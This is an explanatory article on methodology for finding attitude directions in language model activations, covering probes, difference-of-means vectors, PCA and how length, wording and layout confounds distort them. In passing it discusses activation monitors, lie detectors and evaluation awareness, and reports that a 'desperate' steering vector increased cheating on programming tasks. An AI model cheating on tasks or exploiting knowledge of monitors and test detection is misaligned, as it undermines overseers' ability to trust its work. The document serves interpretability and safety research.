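# Controlling length, wording and other surface differences in scenarios that elicit an attitude from language models

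## How scenarios, probes and difference vectors are used to find an attitude

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Each prediction takes a long series of intermediate calculations, and researchers with access to the network can record the resulting numbers. Some researchers search these numbers for attitudes. An attitude here means a stance or state that a researcher writes a scenario to evoke in the model, or to have the model represent, such as anger, dishonesty or the belief that someone is testing it.

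Asking a model directly about an attitude is simpler than examining its internals, but the question can bias the answer. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, discuss this problem for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Asking whether something looks like a test strongly hints that it is one. Researchers therefore write one set of texts with the attitude and one without it, run the model on both, and look for a systematic difference in its internals. Each text is called a stimulus, and each side of the contrast is called a condition.

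Stimuli vary widely in length and number. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts in which one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who feels that emotion.

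### From a text to a vector

The model first splits a stimulus into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. An activation is the value of that total for one token at one layer.

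Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update like this, with h(l, t) for the activation of token t at layer l:

h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + attention(l, t) + MLP(l, t)

The attention term adds information from the tokens up to and including t. The MLP term, the output of a small network inside the layer, transforms the information already at that position. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever enters it stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

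A stimulus of 80 tokens therefore yields 80 activations at each layer, and the usual method needs only one. Heidari and colleagues take the last token's activation. Attention only brings in earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one that can hold information from the whole text. However, chat models wrap a user's message in fixed markers, so the final token may be a line break that is identical in every prompt. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of short-term and long-term preferences, reports that the steering vector was more than eleven times as long after a switch from such a line break to the last token of the actual text. Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness of a request represented at its own last token and the model's coming refusal at the end of the markers.

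The main alternative is to average over tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues average each story from its 50th token on, since the emotion should be apparent by then. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared the mean and the last token with several other ways of pooling, including the highest-scoring token, the highest rolling average, and averages that weight some tokens more heavily. Using only the highest-scoring token makes a probe sensitive to surface wording, because one striking word can determine the score. When this method did well on a set of medical dialogues, McKenzie and colleagues suspected that the labels there depended on specific words.

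Nguyen and colleagues derive their direction from the activation at a single answer token, but score new texts by averaging over all tokens. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, does much the same and warns that a high score may then indicate either "evaluation" or "deployment".

Researchers also have to pick a layer. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly use one about two-thirds of the way through the model, while McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation. Others try every layer and report the best. That is reasonable for exploration, but the reported score for the best of 80 layers will be somewhat too high if researchers use the same items to choose the layer and to score it.

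### Training a probe or subtracting the means

With one vector per stimulus, there are two common ways to go on. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the condition from the activation. The standard choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the activation, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for stimuli with the attitude and low for the rest. In a typical set-up, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, takes last-token activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, rescales them to a common range, and trains a separate probe for each layer with a penalty on large weights.

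The other way needs no training at all. The researcher averages the activations in each condition and subtracts:

v = mean(a with the attitude) − mean(a without it)

To score a new text, one projects its activation onto the difference vector v, which measures how far the activation extends in that direction. A difference vector can therefore serve as a probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception detectors, lists it as a "mass-mean probe" next to logistic regression.

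If the stimuli come in pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same difference vector v as subtracting the two overall means. Pairing therefore helps only through what the writer holds constant between the two texts in each pair.

Studies also differ in the baseline they subtract. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, subtracts the mean activation for neutral text from the mean for each emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues instead subtract the mean over all their emotions, which removes what emotional stories have in common and leaves what is particular to each emotion, such as fear.

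### Reading an AUROC

Most of these studies report how well the scores separate the conditions as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Google's *Classification*, a tutorial for developers, defines this as the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one.

Suppose a fear probe gives two fearful scenarios scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three neutral ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The AUROC is the fraction of the six possible pairs of a fearful and a neutral scenario in which the fearful one scores higher. The 0.9 is higher than all three neutral scores and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the AUROC is five out of six, or 0.83. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A probe that gets 0 ranks every pair the wrong way round, so flipping the sign of its scores would make it perfect.

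AUROC is handy for comparisons because it needs no cut-off between "fearful" and "neutral", but it can make a probe look better than it is. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases when they allowed 1% false alarms. AUROC also doesn't show why the scores differ, since you could calculate it the same way from five word counts instead of the five probe scores.

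### Detecting, comparing and steering

The most direct use of a probe is detection. McKenzie and colleagues want to use one as a monitor. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so scoring them takes about a millionth of the compute that a second language model would need, and doubtful cases can go to a more compute-intensive check. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language account of the emotion work, similarly suggests that a spike in "desperation" could serve as an early warning of bad behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues applied their probe to existing deception tests to find out whether the model's activations already mark those tests as artificial.

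Researchers also compare probe scores between models. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size along a power law. Manek disputes this after sampling more sizes within each family of models and finding that scores rise and fall irregularly in one family and decrease with size in another. Heidari and colleagues compare stages in the training of a single model. Surface differences can distort comparisons like these in ways that are hard to notice. If larger models encode the layout of a prompt more clearly, the AUROC will rise with size even though the attitude has not changed.

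Then there is steering, which means adding the difference vector back into the model while it writes:

a → a + αv

The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. People call v a steering vector when they use it like this. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built such vectors from multiple-choice questions. They paired each question once with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and once with the letter of the opposite answer. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

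The plain difference of means is preferable for a mathematical reason. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) show that the mean of the differences is the single vector that, when added to every "without" activation, brings it closest to its "with" partner in average squared distance. But that result concerns the whole gap between the conditions, which can include differences in length and wording as well as attitude.

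Steering gives stronger evidence than detection in one respect, because it shows that a direction affects what the model does. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues made activities less attractive to Claude by adding the "hostile" vector. But steering doesn't establish what the direction represents. Keeman (2026) points out in *AIPsy-Affect* that the same group's "desperate" vector, which increased cheating on programming tasks, might represent desperation, words associated with "desperate", or both.

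### What counts as an attitude

Most of the evidence comes from studies of emotion, deception, evaluation awareness, stakes and harmfulness, not all of which are attitudes in the everyday sense.

Emotion is the closest fit to an attitude, but Sofroniew and colleagues find that their vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, which may belong to a character in a story. They don't take this to show that the model feels anything. To study deception, researchers have to decide whose beliefs matter. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) say a model lies when it contradicts what it would consistently say as its ordinary assistant self with no incentive to lie, even if it is playing a flat-earther at the time. Evaluation awareness is closer to a belief about the situation than to a feeling about it.

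Stakes and harmfulness are properties of the conversation. McKenzie and colleagues call an interaction high-stakes when the context indicates that the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, and a model can detect this without taking any stance towards it. Stakes and harmfulness belong with the others because researchers look for them with the same method and have the same problems with their stimuli.

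### The trouble with the stimuli

Here is an invented pair of scenarios for finding fear.

*Fearful:* "You run the night monitors at St Brannock's Hospital. At three in the morning an engineer writes that she will erase you before the day shift and keep no copy. You are terrified."

*Neutral:* "You sort invoices for an office. An engineer writes that tonight's batch is ready."

The fearful scenario contains a threat and the neutral one doesn't, which is the difference the researcher wanted. But the fearful scenario is also longer (33 words against 14), contains the word "terrified", and names a hospital. A probe trained on a hundred pairs like this may well reach an AUROC of 1, but it could equally be detecting fear, long texts, one adjective, or hospitals, and the score would be the same. The difference vector has the same problem, because subtracting the means keeps every consistent difference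 between the two sets.

Length, the word "terrified" and the hospital are surface features, which a reader can identify without understanding the situation. A surface feature becomes a confound when it differs systematically between the conditions. If half the scenarios in each condition took place in hospitals, the setting would hardly bias the comparison. The confounds fall into a few groups.

| Family of surface feature | Example of a confound |
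| --- | --- |
| Length | Fearful scenarios run to 33 words, neutral ones to 14 |
| Attitude and sentiment words | "Terrified" or "furious" appears in one condition only |
| Names and topics | Every fearful scenario is set in a hospital |
| Layout and instructions | Test prompts are multiple-choice questions, ordinary prompts are loose chat; or only the dishonest condition includes an order to lie |
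| Shared tokens | Every stimulus in one condition ends in "(A)", every one in the other in "(B)" |

Surface differences in length, wording and topic turn up in real studies. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge sources, text length alone identified texts with specious methods at better than chance. Keeman gives the example of a probe that responds to "I am furious". The probe may have detected anger or only the word, and stimuli that always name the emotion can't distinguish the two. McKenzie and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for high-stakes and low-stakes messages and got samples that relied too heavily on particular words. A probe may also pick up topic instead of emotion if most of the anger scenarios are about money and betrayal.

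In research on evaluation awareness, the main concern is layout, because test prompts mostly look like benchmarks and everyday prompts mostly look like conversation, as Devbunova points out. In deception research, the main concern is instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues note that several earlier lie detectors were trained on data in which the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, was enough to predict whether the answer was honest. Shared tokens can also be a problem. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by whether the answer letter was A or B, whatever the behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues balanced the two letters in their training data for this reason.

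## How a surface difference enters the vector

A short calculation shows how much of each difference between the hospital and office scenarios ends up in the difference vector.

Assume that every property of a text shifts the activation along its own fixed direction. The activation for one stimulus is then a sum:

a = m + t·u + s₁·d₁ + s₂·d₂ + … + e

In this equation, m is what all the stimuli have in common, u is the direction of the attitude, and t is how much of the attitude this stimulus has. Each d is the direction of a surface feature such as length, and the s in front of it is the amount of that feature. The noise e covers everything else that varies from text to text. This is a simplification, since some concepts have curved or multidimensional representations, but Fel, Kowal and colleagues argue in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) that a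 linear probe can often read these concepts too.

Subtracting the mean of one condition from the mean of the other removes m and leaves

v = Δt·u + Δs₁·d₁ + Δs₂·d₂ + … + leftover noise

where each Δ is the gap between the two conditions' averages. The attitude enters in proportion to its gap, and so does every surface feature. Unless the surface contributions happen to cancel, v points along u only if all the other gaps are zero. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that some imbalance can remain even after a researcher has tried to balance the surface features. Confounds enter in the same way in image generation. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), an age direction computed mostly from old men also carries gender.

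### More stimuli, and matched pairs

Collecting more stimuli reduces the noise in v but not the gaps between conditions. If the noise in a single stimulus has a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, the noise left in v has a standard deviation of √(2/n) with n stimuli per condition, which is 0.2 for 50 stimuli and 0.02 for 5,000. But if a prompt makes a language model write longer stories about anger than about calm, a thousand such stories have the same length gap as ten, and the larger set only gives a more precise estimate of a direction that still includes the length difference.

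Matched pairs remove more surface differences, but only of some kinds. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) builds vectors from pairs like "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects. The chef appears in both sentences, so it cancels. Any difference that sometimes favours one side and sometimes the other averages out across the pairs. But "happy" is on one side and "sad" on the other in all 100 pairs, so the difference between those two words stays in the vector at full strength, and adding more subjects wouldn't reduce it.

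The cancellation also requires complete pairs. If a researcher throws out a badly written fearful scenario but keeps its neutral partner, the partner's setting no longer cancels out.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two dimensions at right angles, one for the attitude and one for length. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. The fearful stimuli are on average 1 unit higher on the attitude and 3 units higher on length.

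With enough stimuli the difference vector is (1, 3). Its cosine with the attitude direction, which would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle, is

1 / √(1² + 3²) = 0.32

Its cosine with the length direction is 0.95, so this "fear vector" is mostly a length vector.

To get the AUROC, project the activations onto v after scaling it to length 1. If the noise follows a bell curve, then

AUROC = Φ(gap between the mean scores / (√2 × spread of the scores))

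where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The spread is 1 here. On new data with the same gaps as the training data, the mean scores differ by (1·1 + 3·3)/√10 = 3.16, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. If the fearful and neutral texts have the same average length, the scores differ by only 1/√10 = 0.32 and the AUROC drops to 0.59. If the fearful texts are now the shorter ones by 3 units, the gap is (1 − 9)/√10 = −2.53 and the AUROC is 0.04.

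A vector that pointed exactly along the attitude would score 0.76 in all three cases. The confounded vector scores 0.99 on data like the training set, so a researcher who picks the best-scoring direction on held-out data from the same source will pick the wrong one. The problem shows up only on a stress-test set, where the link between length and fear is absent or reversed.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) found the same pattern in real activations. Klein trained probes and difference vectors on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and controlled how often a second property accompanied the target. In one setting, the target was whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse, and the second property was gender. When the two agreed in 90% of the training texts, the best AUROC was 0.998. Klein then changed only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in each biography.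 Among the Qwen probes and vectors that were practically as accurate as the best one, this edit moved the occupation score by 9% to 42% of the distance between nurses and surgeons.

Training data can create the association even when ordinary language lacks it. Reviewers refer to themselves about equally often in negative and positive product reviews (66% and 68%). After Klein resampled the reviews so that first-person wording agreed with negative sentiment 90% of the time, adding or removing that wording shifted the sentiment score by a median of 12% to 17% of the gap. When the training data had no such correlation, the average shift for the most accurate probes stayed within 8% in either direction.

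### Probes and difference vectors can fail differently

A difference vector depends only on the averages, while a trained classifier also takes into account how much each feature varies within a condition. The simplest formula for this is Fisher's linear discriminant:

w = Σ⁻¹ (mean with the attitude − mean without it)

Σ is the within-condition covariance matrix, which describes how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot. A linear classifier fitted by least squares gives the same direction. With enough data, so does logistic regression if the noise in both conditions is Gaussian with the same covariance.

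Both dimensions had the same spread in the example so far, so w and v pointed the same way. If the standard deviation of length within each condition rises from 1 to 3 and the average gap stays at 3, the difference vector is still (1, 3). The discriminant divides each gap by that dimension's variance, which gives (1/1, 3/9) = (1, 0.33), and its cosine with the attitude rises to 0.95. Short fearful texts and long neutral ones are now common, so length is a poor predictor of the condition.

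| Length gap in the test data | AUROC of the difference vector | AUROC of the discriminant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, as in training | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| −3 (reversed) | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The discriminant does better in every row, but it still performs at chance when the length gap reverses. Varying the length within each condition reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

Conversely, the discriminant can include length when the difference vector does not. Suppose that length has no gap, but the noise in the length dimension correlates at 0.8 with the noise in the attitude dimension. The difference vector is then (1, 0), exactly the attitude. The discriminant points along (1, −0.8), because subtracting some of the length reading cancels noise in the attitude reading. Its cosine with the attitude is only 0.78, but its AUROC is 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the difference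 vector.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of finding a feature's direction in image classifiers. The researchers inserted artificial features into pictures, such as a timestamp on a skin photograph, so that they could find the true direction by comparing each picture with and without the feature. The weights of a classifier trained to detect the feature separated the two groups better, but the difference of means was closer to the true direction at every layer. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) similarly reports that logistic regression can miss the direction separating true from false statements if another feature's direction is not perpendicular to it. Fel and colleagues conclude that the difference of means recovers a concept's direction when other factors are controlled, while a probe may use a different direction that detects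 the concept better. Those other factors are hard to control in fear scenarios.

Balancing the stimuli can give the correct direction, but scores along it can still depend on length, so it may be a poor detector. Suppose the stimuli are perfectly balanced and v equals u, but the length direction has a cosine of 0.6 with u. A text that is 3 units longer will then score 1.8 units higher, which is more than the attitude gap of 1. Klein found this kind of overlap in restaurant reviews, where the directions for food sentiment and service sentiment had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. Klein also ran a simulation with uncorrelated training data. Increasing the overlap between the target and a second property made the probes much more sensitive to the second property, but changed the AUROC of standard probes by at most 0.03. Remedies include the covariance correction and projecting the surface direction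 out of the activations.

### Picking the direction that varies most

Some researchers compute the difference within each pair and run principal component analysis (PCA) on these differences, rather than using the mean difference or a classifier. PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes this as the method used in representation engineering, a family of methods for reading and controlling models, but uses the mean difference instead.

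PCA finds the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most, so it can miss an attitude that differs by the same amount in every pair. Suppose that the fearful text is 1 unit higher on fear in every pair, and 3 units longer in half the pairs and 3 units shorter in the other half. The mean difference is 1 on fear and 0 on length, as it should be. But the variance of the differences is 0 along fear and 9 along length, so the first principal component is length. Skipping the mean subtraction doesn't help, because the mean squared difference is 1 along fear and still 9 along length. A researcher who balances length across the conditions can therefore still get a length vector from PCA.

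Im and Li point out that in the ideal case, where all pairs differ by exactly the same vector, this version of PCA gives no answer because the differences have no variance. They also compared the methods on Llama-7B-Chat. For corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, the difference between the two sets of activations was almost at right angles to the PCA vector. Steering with the mean difference gave the intended answer on 90% of test questions, compared with 68% for PCA on the differences.

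PCA has mostly been a tool for searches without labels, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that such searches easily go wrong. The best-known method at the time, contrast-consistent search (CCS), was meant to find what a model knows without labels for which answers are true. It appends each of two opposite answers to a question, subtracts the average activation for each answer, and trains a probe to give the two versions confident probabilities that add up to one. The paper proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet this condition as well as truth does. The probe only has to output 1 and 0 for the two versions when the question has the property, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't.

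Another experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and a clustering method sorted the reviews by the random word instead. So did many of the 50 CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

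A more natural distraction had much the same effect. When the prompt stated at random that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the methods predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probe may register only whether Alice's word matches the word at the end, rather than her opinion. In another test, no word in the final question indicated Alice's attitude, but earlier examples showed her answering wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. This distraction was less reliable. Almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice on texts about companies, while PCA and clustering remained accurate.

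These distractions were random with respect to the right answer, so they created no systematic difference between the conditions. Logistic regression trained with labels worked well throughout. A random feature like this misleads a method that looks for the largest variation, but a difference of means would average it out.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied the problem with more realistic data and more methods, including probes that learn from labels on an easier task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one correct and one incorrect solution to each of a set of school maths problems, and altered one solution at random. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with the altered solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points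 of their original accuracy when the alteration was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

They also used political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, every method except the PCA ensembles matched political leaning better than accuracy. Layout and grammar thus interfered less than political leaning did, but they were only added at random. A small surface feature that always appears on the same side would still enter a difference vector in full.

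### Why successful steering doesn't settle the question

A vector v that makes a model write more fearfully need not be the fear direction, and Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For small changes, the effect of steering on the model's output is approximately

change in output = αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each direction in the activations. If some direction z has no effect on the output, so that Jz = 0, then v and v + z steer the model identically. There are infinitely many such vectors whenever J has any direction of this kind.

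In the two-dimensional example, suppose later layers don't use the length direction. Steering with (1, 3) then has the same effect as steering with (1, 0), so no test of the model's behaviour can reveal that most of the vector is length. If later layers do use it, steering changes more than fear, and a grader who scores only fear may not notice.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models. They added a random direction at right angles to the steering vector and had classifiers score the resulting text. The average difference in scores was about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. Mean-difference vectors and PCA vectors had similar effects on the scores, even though the cosine similarity between them ranged from −0.54 to +0.32.

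These experiments are weaker than the mathematical argument. When the added direction was as long as the steering vector, it changed Qwen's next-token scores about as much as the steering had, so the outputs clearly differed even if the trait classifiers detected little difference. Im and Li also found that PCA vectors steered much worse than mean differences. But there is separate evidence that quite different vectors can have the same effect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained vectors that make a model treat a codename as a real thing, for instance "City 12345" as London. Training again from a different random start gave a vector with low cosine similarity to the first. Subtracting the codename's activation from that of the real thing gave a vector that also worked well in early layers, and it too was unlike the learned ones.

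### Confound, constituent or consequence

The decomposition has separate terms for the attitude and the surface features, and the researcher has to decide what belongs in each term. A feature that differs between the conditions can be related to the attitude in different ways.

A surface difference is a confound if the writer could change it without changing the attitude. If an engineer at a hospital threatens to erase an AI system in a fearful scenario, the hospital is a confound, because the engineer could make the same threat in an office. A difference is a constituent if it is part of what makes the text express or evoke the attitude. The threat is a constituent, because without it the scenario may no longer be fearful. A difference is a consequence if the attitude produces it, as when angry people write tersely.

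Negation is a borderline case between a confound and part of the opinion itself. It occurs in 64% of the negative reviews in Klein's training data and 30% of the positive ones, but "not good" is also an ordinary way to express a negative opinion. Klein had a language model remove or add negations while keeping the meaning, for example by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails", and kept only the edits that passed two checks. Two other models read samples of the accepted edits and judged that 12% to 22% of the negation edits had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text, against 2% to 14% of the edits to first-person wording. Replacing "not good" with "bad", for instance, removes a negation but also makes the opinion harsher. Klein had even more trouble with toxic comments, where swapping the group that a comment mentions often changed its claim about that group. Only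 13% of those swaps passed the checks in one direction and 29% in the other.

Controlling for a consequence of an attitude can remove part of the attitude the researcher wants to measure. Suppose that angry texts average 1 unit of anger and calm ones 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each condition. Each unit of anger makes a text 1 unit shorter, and length also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. If the researcher keeps only texts of one length, halfway between the two average lengths, the remaining angry texts average 0.75 units of anger and the remaining calm ones 0.25. The matching has halved the attitude gap, because it discards many of the angriest texts for being too short.

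Whether length is a consequence of the attitude depends on where the stimuli come from. If a researcher writes scenarios to evoke fear in a model, the researcher chooses their length. That length isn't evidence of the model's fear, so it is safe to equalise as long as the threat stays intact. If the stimuli are angry messages by people, or stories that a model wrote about angry characters, terseness may come from the anger. A monitor for angry customers can use terseness as long as angry customers stay terse, but a claim that the model represents anger needs evidence that terseness alone doesn't produce the score. If the AUROC falls after matching on length, part of the fall may be because the remaining texts are less angry, so it is worth having readers rate them for anger before attributing the fall to the probe.

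## Matching the conditions on length and shared tokens

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, faced this problem long before language models existed. If the emotional words in an experiment are also longer than the neutral ones, either difference could explain slower reading. Experimenters therefore look for lists that differ in emotion but match in length, frequency and other properties that affect reading, and for decades they did this largely by hand. Matching gets harder as they discover more of these properties. If each one rules out four-fifths of the remaining candidates, matching on three leaves less than 1% of them. Cutler (1981) asked in the subtitle of *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance* whether anyone would still be able to run psycholinguistic experiments in 1990.

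Researchers who work on language models can have a model write thousands of new stimuli, so they are less likely to run out of candidates, but they still have to decide which properties to match. Length is a sensible place to start because it is easy to measure and usually differs between sets of texts written for different purposes.

### How length reaches an activation

Length can change an activation even if the words make no difference. Suppose an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention step, spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. Every text begins with the same start marker, which gets 5% of the head's attention at the last token of a 20-token text and 1.25% at the last token of an 80-token text. The marker therefore contributes four times as much to the last activation of the short text, and later layers can use this difference to infer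 the length. Real heads don't attend evenly, but a fixed token generally shares the attention with more tokens in a longer text. Some models also add a separate signal for each position.

Averaging over tokens doesn't solve this, because the start marker and chat markers make up a larger share of a short text's average. Sofroniew and colleagues skip the opening by averaging from the 50th token on. But this leaves only 11 tokens to average in a 60-token story, compared with 101 in a 150-token story, so the shorter story's average is noisier. Using the highest token score tends to give longer texts higher scores. If token scores were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest of 20 would average 1.87 and the highest of 80 would average 2.43.

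Truncation can turn a difference in length into a difference in endings. If the software cuts every text at 64 tokens, the short scenarios still end in a full stop while many long ones break off mid-sentence, and the last-token activation will reflect that. Devbunova, who also reads the last token, kept every prompt whole. Padding can cause a similar error. Software often processes texts in batches and fills the shorter ones with blank tokens. If the blanks come at the end and the code reads the final position, it returns the activation of a blank for every text except the longest in the batch.

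### Why to count tokens

Two texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually keeps a common word like "office" whole and breaks an invented name like "Brannock" into pieces. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a test of how well models handle grammar when the words are rare, the rare-word sentences have about as many words as the common-word sentences but more tokens. Texts with the same number of characters can also differ in tokens, because digits, symbols and line breaks tend to use more tokens per character than ordinary prose.

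Token counts also depend on the model. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested written instructions for AI agents against control texts of the same length about setting up an office-supply station. In one pair, the control text was 4 tokens shorter than the instructions with one tokenizer (721 against 725) and 6 tokens longer with another (724 against 718). A study that compares several models therefore can't match the token counts exactly for all of them, but it can keep the difference small for each. Word counts are still useful to report because they don't change with the model.

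The token count should include everything the model receives. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) counts tokens only after putting each question into the prompt format.

Some experiments need matching token positions as well as an equal total number of tokens. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) replaces the activations of one sentence with those of its partner, position by position, so each word has to start at the same token position in both sentences. A researcher who reads only the last token can match the texts less strictly, but ending both with the same few words is still worthwhile because the two activations then belong to the same token.

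### Setting limits while writing

The simplest way to match length is to write every scenario within a set range, say 60 to 80 tokens. The researcher gives this range to the person or model writing the scenarios, counts the tokens in each finished text, and revises or discards any text outside the range. If the researcher discards one text of a pair, they also discard its partner.

Restricting all scenarios to the same length range doesn't ensure that the conditions match on length. If every fearful scenario has 76 to 80 tokens and every neutral one has 60 to 64, all of them can fall within the range while length still separates the conditions perfectly. Limiting the difference within each pair, for example to two tokens, is better, as long as the fearful text is longer in only about half the pairs. Otherwise a small but consistent length difference remains in the difference vector.

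Revision can also introduce new differences. The neutral scenario is usually the shorter one because there is less to tell. If the writer pads it with phrases like "on that particular evening", the neutral condition will have more filler than the fearful one. It is less risky to add another ordinary event to the neutral scenario, or to shorten the fearful one without removing the threat.

### Histogram matching

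If the texts already exist, the researcher has to select from them. Devbunova compared benchmark questions with the first messages of real conversations with ChatGPT. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the everyday messages had a median of only 113. Devbunova matched them in three steps:

1. Sort the benchmark questions by length and divide them into 30 bins at the percentiles, so that each bin holds about the same number of questions.
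2. Count the benchmark questions in each bin.
3. Draw the same number of everyday messages from the same range of lengths.

This gave 1,076 prompts on each side, or about 36 per bin, with similar length distributions.

The third step works only if enough of the everyday messages are long. If too few are, the researcher can randomly discard scenarios from the larger condition in each bin until the two counts match. Here is an invented example with 100 fearful and 200 neutral scenarios.

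| Length in tokens | Fearful | Neutral | Kept in each condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20–39 | 10 | 120 | 10 |
| 40–59 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 60–79 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| 80–99 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 70 |

If the typical lengths in the four bins are 30, 50, 70 and 90 tokens, the fearful scenarios average 64 tokens before matching and the neutral ones average 42. After matching, both average 57.

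Scenarios in the same bin can still differ in length, and wider bins allow larger differences. In the 20–39 bin, the fearful scenarios could all have 39 tokens and the neutral ones 20. Percentile bins are widest where texts are scarce, usually among the longest texts, so the widest bins are the ones to check for leftover differences. Matching also changes what the sample represents. The fearful condition has lost 14 of its 20 longest scenarios, which may have contained the most elaborate threats. In Devbunova's data, the remaining everyday messages are unusually long for their kind and may include more pasted text.

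Devbunova's study has four groups of prompts, one for each combination of purpose (test or everyday use) and layout (benchmark or casual). The study matched only two of them on length, the tests in benchmark layout and the everyday messages in casual layout. Everyday messages rewritten as benchmark questions were slightly longer, and the casual test prompts, which are opening lines from a set of dialogues, were shorter. Length should matter little for a probe trained on just the two matched groups. Devbunova also trained a probe on all four groups, where the test prompts were shorter on average than the everyday ones. Length could have helped that probe, although the paper describes length as matched across the evaluation and deployment datasets.

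### Strict pairing

Strict pairing gives each text its own partner of nearly the same length. *FreqBLiMP* pairs its common-word and rare-word items one to one. It matches items with the same token count where possible, allows a difference of one token otherwise, and drops items left without a partner.

Matching can discard most of the data. Nabi studied whether a small model's activations distinguish reasoning from factual recall. Neither is an attitude, but comparing them raises the same problem. The reasoning examples were 500 competition maths problems, and the recall examples came from 14,267 short factual questions. The maths problems were mostly much longer than the questions, and strict pairing left only 20 usable examples.

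Twenty examples are too few for a probe with 1,024 weights. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its accuracy on held-out examples is informative. A held-out accuracy of 90% on 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%. With 400 examples, the interval would be 87% to 93%.

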